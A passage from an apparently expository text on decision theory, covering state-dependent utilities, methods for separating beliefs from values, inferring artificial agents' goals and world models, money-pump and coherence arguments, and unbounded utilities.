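Suppose an event E has a probability of 0.1 and can happen only if the cautious husband's wife survives. A $100 bet on E is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to him, while a $100 bet on her death is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5, so he seems to think E is more likely than her death. With a $9 prize, the bets are worth 0.9 and 1.5, so he seems to think the opposite. These preferences violate Savage's axiom about stakes. Baccelli notes that they are not irrational, since a person's attitude to risk may well depend on what has happened to him.

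The husband who renounces money breaks the other axiom, because he prefers more money to less overall, but not if his wife dies. In these two cases, the decision theorist can at least see that something is wrong. In the last two, Mr Smith satisfies every axiom, so Savage's method returns a single probability function, but the wrong one. A surgeon who thinks his wife has an even chance of surviving would appear to be certain that she will.

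Savage replied that the example describes the outcomes badly. Mr Smith doesn't care only about money, so his outcomes should be "$50 and the operation has failed" and "$50 and the operation has succeeded". These can have different utilities without either utility depending on the state. The reply fits the rule that an outcome must include whatever the agent cares about, but Baccelli sees drawbacks. It adds more nonsensical acts to Savage's theory, such as one that results in "$50 and the operation has succeeded" when the operation has failed. It also rules out state-dependent utility altogether, although insurance economists routinely assume it, for instance when they let the value of money depend on a person's health.

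In *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed that the "unique" probability depends on which prizes we treat as having the same value in every state. Their example uses two currencies whose exchange rate depends on the state. In a simpler version, a pound buys one euro in state A and two euros in state B, and an agent is indifferent between a bet that pays £1 in A and one that pays £1 in B. Suppose her utility is proportional to the money at stake. If pounds have the same value in both states, each state has a probability of 1/2. But €1 is worth £1 in A and only 50p in B, so she values a bet of €1 on A twice as much as the same bet on B. If euros have the same value in both states instead, A has a probability of 2/3.

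An agent's preferences can fit a state-independent utility whether the bets pay in pounds or euros. But if the exchange rate differs between states, the two currencies can't both have a constant value across those states. A researcher who offers only pounds will therefore infer different beliefs from one who offers only euros.

### Finding the utilities first

The economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed measuring utilities separately and then dividing them out of the products of probability and utility. The method begins with the two walkers' ordinary choices. For both walkers, carrying the umbrella rather than getting wet in rain adds 0.24 to expected utility, and being unburdened rather than carrying it on a dry day adds 0.14.

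Next, we ask each walker to compare lotteries whose prizes include the weather. For example, she might choose between carrying the umbrella through rain for certain and a lottery that gives her either an unburdened walk on a dry day or a soaking in the rain. Each lottery specifies the probability of each kind of weather, so her own forecast doesn't affect her answer. The first walker is indifferent when the chance of the unburdened walk is 0.8, and the second when it is about 0.34 (0.48/1.4). Similar comparisons give the other utilities, and we can then divide.

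| | First walker | Second walker |
|---|---|---|
| Utility gap in rain | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Utility gap on a dry day | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| Probability of rain | 0.24/0.8 = 0.3 | 0.24/0.48 = 0.5 |
| Probability of no rain | 0.14/0.2 = 0.7 | 0.14/0.28 = 0.5 |

This recovers the beliefs of the cautious husband, the one who renounces money, and the one who enjoys everything half as much. It fails for the husband who would care about nothing, because there is no utility gap to divide by. But we could still tell from his answers whether he refuses to bet on his wife's death because he considers it impossible or because he wouldn't care about anything if she died. Only in the first case will he prefer some sums of money to others on the supposition that she has died.

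The drawback is that nobody can face these comparisons as choices. A walker can decide whether to carry an umbrella but not whether it rains, so no choice of hers could show that she prefers a dry day without the umbrella to a wet day with it. Baccelli calls the comparisons "impossible choices" and argues that every complete solution needs something like them if the agent can't influence the events. The two walkers, for example, choose alike among all acts, so only evidence of another kind can distinguish them.

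How much of this evidence we need depends on the axioms. In a system that Karni and Schmeidler published with Karl Vind in 1983, the agent supposes one set of probabilities for the states, which the researcher selects. Karni and Mongin (2000), in *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*, point out that this selection is arbitrary and that the resulting beliefs need not be unique. An earlier system by Karni and Schmeidler makes them unique. Its probabilities can differ from those given by Anscombe and Aumann's theorem even when the agent's preferences look state-independent, and in that case Karni and Mongin hold that the earlier system gives the agent's real beliefs. For the husband who enjoys everything half as much, for example, Anscombe and Aumann's method gives his wife a 2/3 chance of survival, while the comparison of lotteries gives 1/2.

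Karni and Schmeidler, in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, base their theory on how an agent's preferences between acts change when she gets new information about the states. Only some kinds of information reveal a difference between the two walkers. Suppose both see dark clouds and think such clouds are twice as likely before rain as before a dry afternoon. For both walkers, this doubles the products for rain relative to those for dry weather, so they still choose alike. But if both become convinced that the chance of rain is exactly 0.3, the first walker takes the umbrella and the second leaves it, because taking it is now worth 0.928 to the second walker and leaving it 0.98. To use this difference, the neighbour must know what the walker now believes, at least in one situation.

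From 1961, Jacques Drèze extended the theory to agents who can influence events. An archer who stands to win $100 if he misses a target may miss on purpose, so his bets are a poor guide to how good he thinks his aim is. But what people give up to make an event more likely is evidence of how much they care about it, so their efforts can help to separate values from beliefs. This evidence isn't available for the walker, who can't affect the weather, or for Mr Smith, who can't affect the result of the operation once it is in other surgeons' hands.

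### Jeffrey's theory has no unique probabilities

Jeffrey's propositions can include anything the agent cares about, so his theory doesn't need prizes with a constant value. But Bolker's theorem implies that the agent's preferences still don't determine unique probabilities.

Let the desirability U of a proposition that is certain to be true be 0, and let some other proposition have a desirability of 1. For a suitable number λ, define

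P′(X) = P(X)(1 + λU(X))

U′(X) = U(X)(1 + λ) / (1 + λU(X))

The new pair represents the same preferences as the old one. If desirabilities have an upper limit *sup* and a lower limit *inf*, λ can be any number between −1/*sup* and −1/*inf*.

For a small case, suppose the walker considers three kinds of weather, and let λ = 0.5.

| | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
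| Cloudy but dry | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Rain | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.3 | −2 |

"It will be dry" has a desirability of (0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0)/0.5 = 0.8 with the original numbers and (0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 0)/0.7, or about 0.86, with the new ones. Both values are between those of clouds and sunshine. "It won't be sunny" falls from −0.67 to −1.5, which is still between clouds and rain. "It won't be cloudy" stays at 0. Every comparison is the same, even though rain is more likely than sunshine under P and half as likely as sunshine under P′.

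The transformation works because it moves some of the value into the probabilities. Multiplying the two formulas gives P′(X)U′(X) = (1 + λ)P(X)U(X), so every product of probability and desirability is multiplied by 1 + λ. The new probability is the old one plus λ times the old product. The new probabilities and products still add across mutually exclusive propositions, so the averaging rule holds. U′ rises whenever U rises, so the preference order stays the same.

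In the example, λ can be anything between −1 and 1.25, because some probability would become negative beyond these limits. If desirabilities have no upper limit, λ can't be negative, because 1 + λU would fall below 0 for some very good proposition. Similarly, λ can't be positive if they have no lower limit. The probabilities are therefore unique only if desirabilities are unbounded in both directions.

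Joyce restored uniqueness without requiring unbounded desirabilities by adding a second relation, "more likely than", which has its own axioms and doesn't reduce to preferences. The walker's opinion that rain is more likely than sunshine then rules out P′. If suitable axioms connect the two relations, there is exactly one probability function, and the utilities are unique up to positive affine transformation.

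### Asking people, or denying that there is anything more to know

Joyce's solution suggests asking people what they believe. Economists have been reluctant to do this because they want the beliefs people act on, which may differ from the ones they state. A common compromise is to pay people for accurate forecasts, but such a payment is also a bet. Suppose Mr Smith states a probability q that his wife will survive, and loses a sum proportional to (1 − q)² if she survives or q² if she dies. If he thinks the odds are even, he normally does best to say 1/2. But if money is worth half as much to him when she dies, he does best to say 2/3, the same wrong answer as before. An unpaid, sincere opinion would be more informative here, although we would have to trust that it was sincere.

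The other response is to deny that there is a further fact. On this view, having certain beliefs and utilities just is having the preferences that they represent, so the two walkers don't differ. One difficulty is explaining why we should describe people as expected utility maximisers, since other descriptions fit their choices equally well. For example, we could say that the first walker has a degree of belief of 0.09 in rain and 0.49 in dry weather, and weights each outcome by the square root of her degree of belief. These degrees of belief don't add up to 1, and she doesn't maximise expected utility relative to them, but she makes the same choices.

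A defender could answer that probabilities and utilities are convenient replacements for the everyday ideas of belief and desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg consider them poor replacements. Lyle Zynda has suggested instead that some facts about belief don't depend on preferences and that these facts narrow down the acceptable descriptions, but anyone who takes this view has to say what the facts are.

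The denial is also hard to accept in Mr Smith's case. His wife is asking about her chances, not how he would bet. If he thinks her chances are even, telling her they are two in three could change her decision about the operation. Baccelli adds that economics can't easily do without beliefs either, because many of its results assume that several people start from the same probabilities.

Mongin (2011) argues against the view, which he associates with the philosopher Donald Davidson, that decision theory improves on everyday psychology but still can't separate desire from belief empirically. Mongin thinks decision theory overcomes some of everyday psychology's limits. Given the results above, both could be partly right. Choices between ordinary acts don't separate desire from belief on their own, but they can when combined with comparisons of stated lotteries or judgements of likelihood. All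 these methods assume that the agent maximises expected utility.

### Goals and world models of artificial agents

Researchers face the same question when they try to infer an artificial agent's goals from its behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann ask what we can infer without assuming that the agent is rational. They divide an agent into a reward function, which measures what it wants, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour. A planner may maximise the reward, or it may be biased, careless or perverse.

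Suppose we see the walker take her umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.3. Three descriptions that fit are:

- she maximises expected utility, with utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0
- she minimises expected utility, with utilities of −1, −0.8 and 0
- she takes the umbrella whatever her utilities are, and all her utilities are 0

With Savage's axioms, we at least learned which prizes the agent prefers. Here we can't learn even that, because the second walker in this list most wants to get wet but always fails to.

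Preferring simpler descriptions does not exclude the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If a planner and a reward function fit the agent, running the planner on the reward function reproduces the agent's behaviour, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But a planner that ignores its reward and reproduces the behaviour, paired with a reward of 0 for everything, is only a few instructions longer than the behaviour, so it is almost as simple as any pair that fits can be. The same is true of a planner that maximises a reward for doing whatever the agent does anyway, and of one that minimises the negative of that reward.

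A sensible description of a person is likely to be more complex. To say that the walker wants to stay dry but misjudges the weather when she is tired, we must specify which of her choices are mistakes, and her behaviour alone doesn't show this. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that inferring what people want requires assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions can't come from observation.

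In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt reached a more positive result for the case where the agent's goal is known but its world model is not. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026), a survey for mathematicians, explains the method with a choice between two medical treatments. A hidden variable determines which treatment works, and the agent's score depends on curing the patient. We set the variable to 1 with probability α, tell the agent that we have done so, and watch which treatment it chooses as we vary α.

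Suppose treatment A works only when the variable is 1, and then cures a fraction a of patients. Treatment B works only when the variable is 0, and then cures a fraction b. If a cure is worth 1 and anything else 0, A has an expected utility of αa and B has (1 − α)b, where α is the probability that the variable is 1. Suppose the agent switches from B to A when α reaches 0.4. The expected utilities are equal at that point, so 0.4a = 0.6b, and the agent must treat B as two thirds as effective as A. If we know that the agent expects A to cure 90% of patients when the variable is 1, it must expect B to cure 60% when the variable is 0.

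This inference depends on knowing the utilities. Another agent might think that both treatments work 90% of the time, but value a cure by B at only 2/3 because of its side effects. For this agent, the expected utilities at α = 0.4 are 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and 0.6 × 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.36, so it switches at the same point. The two agents have different beliefs and values, but for each treatment their probability times their utility is the same.

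Richens and Everitt's theorem generalises the method. It describes the world by a network of variables in which arrows represent causes, and it makes the following assumptions:

- we know the agent's utility function
- the agent's decision affects its utility directly, but doesn't change the environmental variables that its utility depends on
- we can alter individual variables or hide some of the agent's observations, and the agent knows which change we have made
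- after every such change, the agent's expected utility is within δ of the best it could achieve

The theorem also excludes exceptional cases, such as two causal effects cancelling exactly. Under these conditions, the agent's choices determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility. The error is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. To build the model, we mix pairs of changes in varying proportions and record the proportions at which the agent's decision switches. Each switch gives an equation for one unknown probability, as with the treatments.

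In 2025, Richens and colleagues proved a related result for agents that can pursue many different goals, which can require many steps, in an environment that we don't change. The environment must have finitely many states, the agent must observe them fully, and every state must be reachable from every other. We tell the agent its goal each time, and its chance of success must be at least some fixed fraction of the best possible chance.

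For example, we could ask a robot to try a certain jump ten times and offer it two goals. It can start with one action and aim for more than k successful jumps, or start with another and aim for at most k. If each jump has a 70% chance of success, an ideal robot chooses "more than k" when k is six, since the probability of more than six successes is about 0.65. It switches to "at most k" when k is seven, since the probability of more than seven is only about 0.38. From this switch at seven out of ten, we can estimate that the robot expects each jump to succeed 70% of the time. The error in such estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for goals that chain n subgoals, so making the goals four times as long halves it. Levine notes that this holds even for agents that usually fail.

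These theorems don't conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's, because they start from different information. Armstrong and Mindermann start with only the agent's behaviour and leave open both what it wants and how well it pursues it. Richens and his colleagues take the agent's goal as known and assume that it pursues that goal well enough, so only the world model has to be found. An agent that minimises the negative of a utility function behaves just like one that maximises the function, but this doesn't matter once the goal is fixed. Levine also says that goals and world models can't both be recovered from behaviour without further assumptions.

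The competence requirement limits what we can learn about an agent's mistakes. Richens and Everitt's agent succeeds after every change, so it must respond to the world roughly as it is, and the model we extract from it is close to the true one. Levine gives the example of a delivery drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map labels a highway as the destination. Richens and Everitt's theorem doesn't apply to the drone, because the drone fails, so we can't use the theorem to find out whether the drone has a bad map or a strange goal. Even for a competent agent, the extracted model describes what its choices imply, and we would have to look inside the agent to find out whether anything there corresponds to that model.

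## What expected utility maximisation requires of an agent

To infer the walker's beliefs or values from what she does, we have to assume that she chooses the option she values most. The expected utility property doesn't guarantee this, because it concerns only how an agent values lotteries. Suppose the walker values taking the umbrella at 0.8 and leaving it at 0.7, but leaves it behind out of habit. She has the property but isn't an expected utility maximiser, since a maximiser chooses an available action with the highest expected utility.

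Someone can also choose like a maximiser without explicitly valuing lotteries. Suppose another walker has the same tastes but takes the umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 20%. With those tastes, taking it is better exactly when the chance is above 20%, so her rule always picks the better action.

### What a maximiser needs

In *On expected utility*, Carlsmith (2022) says that an expected utility maximiser assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes of her actions, assigns utilities to those outcomes, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

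An agent's utilities have to stay the same from one decision to the next. A sore shoulder may lower the utility of carrying the umbrella from 0.8 to 0.6, but then we have to treat her as an agent with new tastes. If her utilities could change at every choice without any such reason, we could describe any series of choices as maximising expected utility.

She also needs a probability distribution for each action, and its probabilities must add up to 1. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, imagines someone who assigns a coin a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. If she values apples in proportion to their number, she is willing to trade one apple for 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, because the offer seems to her to be worth 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. She is certain to lose a fifth of an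 apple. If her probabilities instead add up to 0.9, she refuses to swap one apple for a certain 1.1 apples, because she values the 1.1 apples at 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99.

The agent's probabilities must not depend on her wishes. Suppose the evidence supports a 0.3 chance of rain, but the walker hopefully puts it at 0.1 whenever she imagines going without the umbrella. Leaving it then seems worth 0.9, more than the 0.8 from taking it, so she leaves it. By the evidence, leaving it is worth only 0.7. If she always put the chance of rain at 0.1, she would still be maximising expected utility, but with a poor forecast. Instead, her probability of rain changes with what she stands to lose, so she has no single forecast.

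Next, she has to average the utilities of each action's possible results, weighting each by its probability. An agent who considers only the worst result of each action takes the umbrella even when the chance of rain is 1%, and one who considers only the best result leaves it even when the chance is 99%. Finally, she has to choose the action with the highest average, or any one of them if several tie.

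A maximiser need not be selfish or have any other particular goal. Yudkowsky and alexei note in *Expected utility agent* that the utilities can reflect selfishness, altruism or a desire for paperclips. A maximiser can also be averse to risk in money, like the person whose utility for x pounds is √x. It need not calculate, as the 20% rule shows.

### Averaging when there is only one choice

The reason to average is less obvious when an agent will face a choice only once. Carlsmith compares saving one life for certain with a 1% chance of saving a thousand. If each life has the same value, the second option is worth ten lives on average and the first is worth one, but an agent who takes the second has a 99% chance of saving nobody.

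A common defence of maximising expected utility is that it gives better results in the long run. Someone who took a 1% chance of saving a thousand people often enough would almost certainly save about ten times as many people as someone who always chose the alternative. Carlsmith finds this defence inadequate, because some choices come only once and repeated gambles can all fail together. Suppose the thousand people survive only if seven particular digits of π are all odd, which has a chance of a little under 1%. Someone who bets on the same seven digits every time will either always succeed or always fail.

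Thoma reports an argument by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew that doesn't depend on the agent facing the same choice repeatedly. If utility covers everything an agent cares about, she should follow her best estimate of the utility each action will bring. A result by Bruno de Finetti shows that the best estimate is the average weighted by her probabilities. Suppose a walker's utility from leaving her umbrella at home is 1 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains. She gives a dry day a probability of 0.7 but estimates the utility of leaving the umbrella at 0.75. If we measure her total error by the sum of the squared distances from the truth, changing both numbers to 0.725 would reduce it from 0.1525 to about 0.1513 if the day is dry, and from 1.0525 to about 1.0513 if it rains. Unless her two numbers agree, another pair will always have a smaller total error whatever the weather.

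The step from estimating an option's utility to choosing an option is the weak point. Someone who dislikes uncertainty could accept that 0.7 is the best estimate of the utility of leaving the umbrella and still prefer a sure 0.65. Carlsmith and many others therefore rely on arguments about consistency between choices.

### Numbers in the head and numbers in the description

The 20% rule raises the question of whether a maximiser's utilities have to exist anywhere in her mind. Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator, Robert, who wants only to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. He can buy a liver transplant that saves one child for $1,000,000, or a dialysis machine that saves three people for $100,000. If he buys the transplant and rejects the machine, he could save more people by buying the machine instead. If no reallocation of his budget would save more lives, there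 is some price per life below which he buys the options and above which he rejects them, apart from options too large for his budget.

Suppose an agent accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life saved, rejects every option that costs more than $600,000, and has no options in between. We can describe him as valuing a life at $510,000 or at $590,000, since both figures fit all his choices. Either description can fit even if he has never thought of putting a price on a life and would be ashamed to do so.

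Thoma uses "constructivist" for the view that utilities and probabilities are only convenient ways to describe preferences like Robert's. Realists hold that utilities and probabilities measure something psychological, such as the strength of a desire or belief. The advice to maximise expected utility means different things on the two views. For a realist, the walker who leaves her umbrella behind out of habit fails to do what is best given her own desires and beliefs. A constructivist can't give this advice to someone whose preferences violate the axioms, because that person has no utility function to maximise. The constructivist can only advise her to change her preferences until they satisfy the axioms, and then act on them.

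In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) asks whether advanced AI will behave as if it maximised expected utility, and sets aside what happens inside the system because this makes no difference to prediction. That is true if the description fits all of the system's behaviour, but we usually see only part of that behaviour. The walker who weighs utilities and the one with the 20% rule act alike while their tastes stay the same. If both get sore shoulders and the utility of carrying the umbrella falls to 0.6, the first will take it only when the chance of rain is above 40%, while the second will keep to 20% until she revises her rule.

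### Paying to go in circles

The best-known arguments for the axioms try to show that anyone who violates them can lose money for nothing. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, begins with an academic in 1955 who has been offered a full professorship at $5,000 a year. The university could instead offer her an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each step up in rank is worth more to her than $500. But she prefers assistant to full, because the extra $1,000 matters more to her than the higher rank.

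The dean offers to replace her full professorship with the assistant one for a $20 bribe, and she pays. She pays another $20 to go from assistant to associate, and another $20 to go from associate back to full. She now has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the offers.

She can avoid this if she knows the dean's plan. She would pay to become a full professor at the third offer, so accepting the second would leave her a full professor who has paid $60. Refusing the second would leave her an assistant professor who has paid $20. She prefers the latter, so she would refuse. At the first offer, she therefore expects that accepting will leave her an assistant professor, which she prefers to her current contract by more than $20. She accepts the first offer and pays nothing more.

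Gustafsson describes another scheme that works against people who look ahead. The dean announces three offers, and the deal ends as soon as she accepts one:

- pay $20 and keep the full professorship
- exchange it for the associate professorship
- exchange it for the assistant professorship

If the third offer came, she would accept it, because she prefers assistant to full. At the second offer, she is therefore choosing between associate and assistant, and she would take associate. At the first, she is choosing between associate and a full professorship that costs $20. She pays if the higher rank is worth more than $20 to her, even though she could have kept the same contract for nothing by refusing all three offers.

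Paying is sensible given how she expects to choose later, so Gustafsson criticises the cycle in her preferences that makes this expectation correct. Reasoning backwards from the last choice often requires assuming that someone will choose rationally even after making a mistake, which is hard to justify. This scheme doesn't need that assumption, because the recommended choice ends the deal at once.

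Yudkowsky describes a scheme for taking money from people who violate independence. We can adapt it to the walker who would take her umbrella on a walk, but prefers to leave it when a coin toss may cancel the walk. Her umbrella is already in her bag. Before the toss, she pays a friend a penny to take it out. If the walk goes ahead, she pays another penny to have it put back. If the toss cancels the walk, she has still lost the first penny. Either way, she would have been better off leaving the umbrella in the bag.

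This version also fails against someone who looks ahead, since she would foresee reversing the first change. Gustafsson argues that more careful versions succeed, and that there are compelling money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence.

These arguments rest on more than the axioms of probability. Gustafsson assumes that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free. He also assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force someone to do so in even one possible situation, however unlikely, because being rational shouldn't be a matter of luck. The second assumption is reasonable for evaluating preferences but much less helpful for predicting how a person or machine will behave, since an agent that never faces such a situation has no losses to learn from.

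### Preferences with gaps

Completeness has caused the most dispute. Thoma gives Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between caring for his sick mother and joining the French Resistance. We might say that he neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them. If he were indifferent, the offer of a slightly better position in the Resistance would make him join. So if the offer leaves him as undecided as before, his preferences violate completeness.

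Writers on AI safety have often claimed that coherence theorems show that advanced AI will behave like an expected utility maximiser. These theorems supposedly prove that any agent that doesn't behave this way is liable to follow a dominated strategy, one that is worse than another available strategy in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) examined the theorems these writers cite and found that none proves this. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker connect axioms to a utility function and don't concern dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which use sets of bets that guarantee a loss, constrain only probabilities. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

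The case for completeness would therefore have to rest on a money pump. Suppose someone owns a Fabergé egg and can't rank it against her lost wedding album, and adding or subtracting a dollar or two doesn't change that. She can keep the egg, or give it up for a choice between getting the album and buying the egg back for $1. She doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so she may give up the egg. She doesn't prefer the album to the egg minus $1, so she may then buy the egg back. If she does both, she has the egg she started with and one dollar less.

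But she doesn't have to. Thornley proposes that she never choose anything worse than an option she has already turned down. So after giving up the free egg, she takes the album at the second choice. If her strict preferences are transitive and she knows which offers are coming, this policy protects her from every money pump for completeness and never makes her act against a preference.

Gustafsson had already constructed a pump that he considers forcing. It has four offers, and again the deal ends when she accepts one:

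| Offer | If she accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | She keeps the egg and pays $1 |
| 2 | She keeps the egg and pays $2 |
| 3 | She exchanges the egg for the album |
| 4 | She exchanges the egg for the album and pays $1 |

At the fourth offer, she might accept or refuse. If she refuses the third, she might therefore end up paying for an album she could have had for free, and she couldn't gain anything better than the album. So she would accept the third offer. At the second, she is choosing between the album and an egg that costs $2, and might take either. If she refuses the first offer, she might then pay $2 instead of $1, and she couldn't get any result she prefers, so she accepts and pays the $1.

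Thornley's policy blocks this pump too. She will not pay for the album at the fourth offer if she has already turned it down for free, and she will not pay $2 for the egg at the second offer if she has already turned it down for $1. So if she refuses the first offer, she ends up with the egg or the album and pays nothing.

The two philosophers disagree about whether past options should matter. Gustafsson's argument assumes that a rational choice depends only on what is still available. On this view, the free album is a sunk cost by the fourth offer, and the agent is mistaken to refuse to pay for the album because it was free earlier. Gustafsson also argues against resolute agents, who stick to a plan they made earlier. Thornley can answer that the agent has no preference between the egg and an album that costs $1, so her memory only breaks a tie. Gustafsson's assumption is doubtful as a prediction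 about machines, because a system that records its offers could easily follow the policy.

Some readers replied to Thornley that the theorems are real and plainly concern coherence. He answered that he was using a definition from earlier writers. Another reply was that an exploiter could use the gaps in an agent's preferences to complete a cycle, and that the complete class theorem supplies the rest of the argument. Thornley answered that the cyclic money pump rules out only cycles, while the theorem requires transitivity. For example, someone who is indifferent to every one-cent difference but prefers a billion dollars to nothing violates transitivity without having a cycle of strict preferences.

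Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so those arguments also depend on it. Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds if we consider only how a system behaves, but he leaves the question open and looks for a failure in the argument for continuity instead. The walker from the earlier example would rather carry an umbrella than accept any chance of getting wet, but she would rather pay a penny and stay dry without the umbrella than carry it. So she would pay a penny to remove a 10% chance of rain from a walk without the umbrella, and would pay the same to remove a 1% or 0.01% chance. This looks strange, but she never suffers a certain loss, because each penny removes a risk of getting wet. Gustafsson agrees that there is no true money pump for continuity.

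According to Harris's summary of the paper, Bales rejects all three claims that would let us predict an advanced AI's behaviour by treating it as an expected utility maximiser: that it will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict what a maximiser will do. Bales thinks it is sometimes more useful to ask what goals a system is likely to develop than to look for a formal model of its decisions.

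In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton use such doubts to challenge expected utility as a standard for people and machines. They argue that a rational agent need not comply with the theory, and that the theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. They would judge an AI system by standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, and they think the people it affects should negotiate those standards. Defenders of expected utility can accept that the theory doesn't settle which preferences are acceptable, and Yudkowsky stresses that consistency doesn't determine what to value. The disagreement is over whether rationality requires this kind of consistency, which depends largely on whether a rational agent's preferences must be complete.

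### Any behaviour maximises something

In 2018, Rohin Shah objected that the claim that an agent maximises expected utility may have no content. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) restates the objection using the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. The creature maximises expected utility if its utility function assigns 1 to whatever it actually does in each situation and 0 to anything else.

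Any behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function if the outcomes are complete histories of the world, including everything the agent does. One such function assigns 1 to every history in which all the agent's actions are the ones it would in fact take, and 0 to all others. By acting as it does, the agent is certain to get 1, and no other behaviour could get more. The academic who pays the dean $60 also maximises a utility function of this kind.

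Shah's point is consistent with the theorem that no utility function represents cyclic preferences, because the theorem concerns preferences over a fixed set of outcomes, such as the three contracts. If outcomes are instead complete histories, a full professorship at the start and a full professorship after three bribes are different outcomes, so the academic never returns to the outcome she started with.

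Carlsmith replies that not every set of preferences fits some utility function. He admits it is hard to say what preferences a creature has, if any, but treats that as a separate question. He also suggests a way to tell that a twitching man doesn't value his twitches. Suppose the man is offered two buttons, one that creates a world in which he twitches in exactly this way and one that creates a world in which he is healthy. If he valued the twitching, he would press the first, but in fact he would hit one of them at random. The invented utility function fits what he did but wrongly predicts what he would do if offered the choice.

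We can also give the claim content by restricting what counts as an outcome, but the restriction has to be sensible. If an outcome is the state of the world at a single moment, going in a circle accomplishes nothing, and the academic's choices are inconsistent. But so are the choices of anyone who tires herself out on a circular walk for pleasure. She cares about the walk itself, which a description of the final moment leaves out.

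Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires everyone to be indifferent between them. Under this rule, Maurice, who thought it cowardly to stay at home when he could go to the mountains, may distinguish staying home as a coward from staying home without cowardice. The academic cannot escape the money pump by claiming that "a full professorship for $20 when I could have had it for free" is a separate outcome that she dislikes. Thoma describes a different rule, by Philip Pettit, under which outcomes are distinct when they differ in some quality the agent cares about.

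Gustafsson's rule lets the axioms rule out some preferences, but it requires a judgement about which differences are reasonable to care about, and that judgement doesn't follow from the axioms. To apply Pettit's rule, we need to know what the agent cares about before we look at her preferences. Similarly, a prediction that some machine will maximise expected utility is incomplete until we specify which outcomes the utilities are assigned to. The prediction rules out a great deal of behaviour if the outcomes are amounts of money, but none if they are complete histories.

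### Gambles without a finite average

An agent can average utilities only if the average exists. This is guaranteed when a lottery has finitely many outcomes, which is all that the theorem covers in the form we proved. It can fail when there are infinitely many. In a gamble that Nicolas Bernoulli devised, known as the St Petersburg paradox, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 if it happens on the second, and twice as much for each further toss. The expected payoff is

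½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite, although most people would pay only a small sum to play.

Daniel Bernoulli's logarithmic utility function solves this version. If the utility of x dollars is the base-2 logarithm of x, and we ignore what the player already owns, the prizes have utilities of 1, 2, 3 and so on. The game's expected utility is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + … = 2, which is the utility of $4.

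But we can raise the prizes to $4, $16, $256, $65,536 and so on, squaring each to get the next. Their utilities are 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, so every term of the sum is 1 again and the expected utility is infinite. We can do the same with any utility function without an upper limit by choosing, for the n-th toss, an outcome with utility of at least 2ⁿ.

Infinite expected utilities are incompatible with the continuity and independence axioms. Suppose a gamble L has infinite expected utility. Continuity requires some mixture of L and getting wet to be exactly as good as carrying the umbrella. But any mixture with a positive chance of L has infinite expected utility and is better than carrying the umbrella, while a mixture with no chance of L is just getting wet, which is worse. Independence requires that mixing L with something worse make it worse, but an even chance of L or getting wet has the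 same infinite expected utility as L. If a gamble's prizes and losses both grow without limit, its expected utility may be undefined.

If utility is bounded above and below, every average of utilities lies within the same bounds, so the expected utility equation gives a finite value to every lottery with countably many outcomes (outcomes that we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on). If utility is unbounded, some of these lotteries have no finite expected utility, and anyone who wants unbounded utilities has to leave them out of the ranking.

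Suppose the walker's utilities are bounded, running from 0 to at most 1, and her present life is at 0.99. She will refuse any gamble with more than a 1% chance of the worst outcome, however wonderful the prize. She also can't value every additional life saved equally if there is no limit to how many she might save. Without a bound, though, any chance of a prize, however tiny, is better than a sure good if the prize is large enough. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Carlsmith's best guess is that the answer involves bounded utilities, though he doesn't expect to like it. A bound would also rule out unique probabilities in Jeffrey's theory.

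### Too many possibilities to calculate

Even finite averages are often impractical to calculate. Someone with 20 yes-or-no decisions has 2²⁰ possible plans, or more than a million. If the results depend on 20 uncertain facts, there are also more than a million states, so a complete table of plans and states has about a trillion entries. Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation in complicated problems.

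Completeness is less of a burden than it seems, because an agent could have a method for comparing any two options instead of storing every comparison. Gustafsson compares preferences to a pocket calculator, which can find any sum without storing the sum of every pair of numbers. The method still has to be quick enough to use and give consistent answers, and the size of the table makes both difficult.

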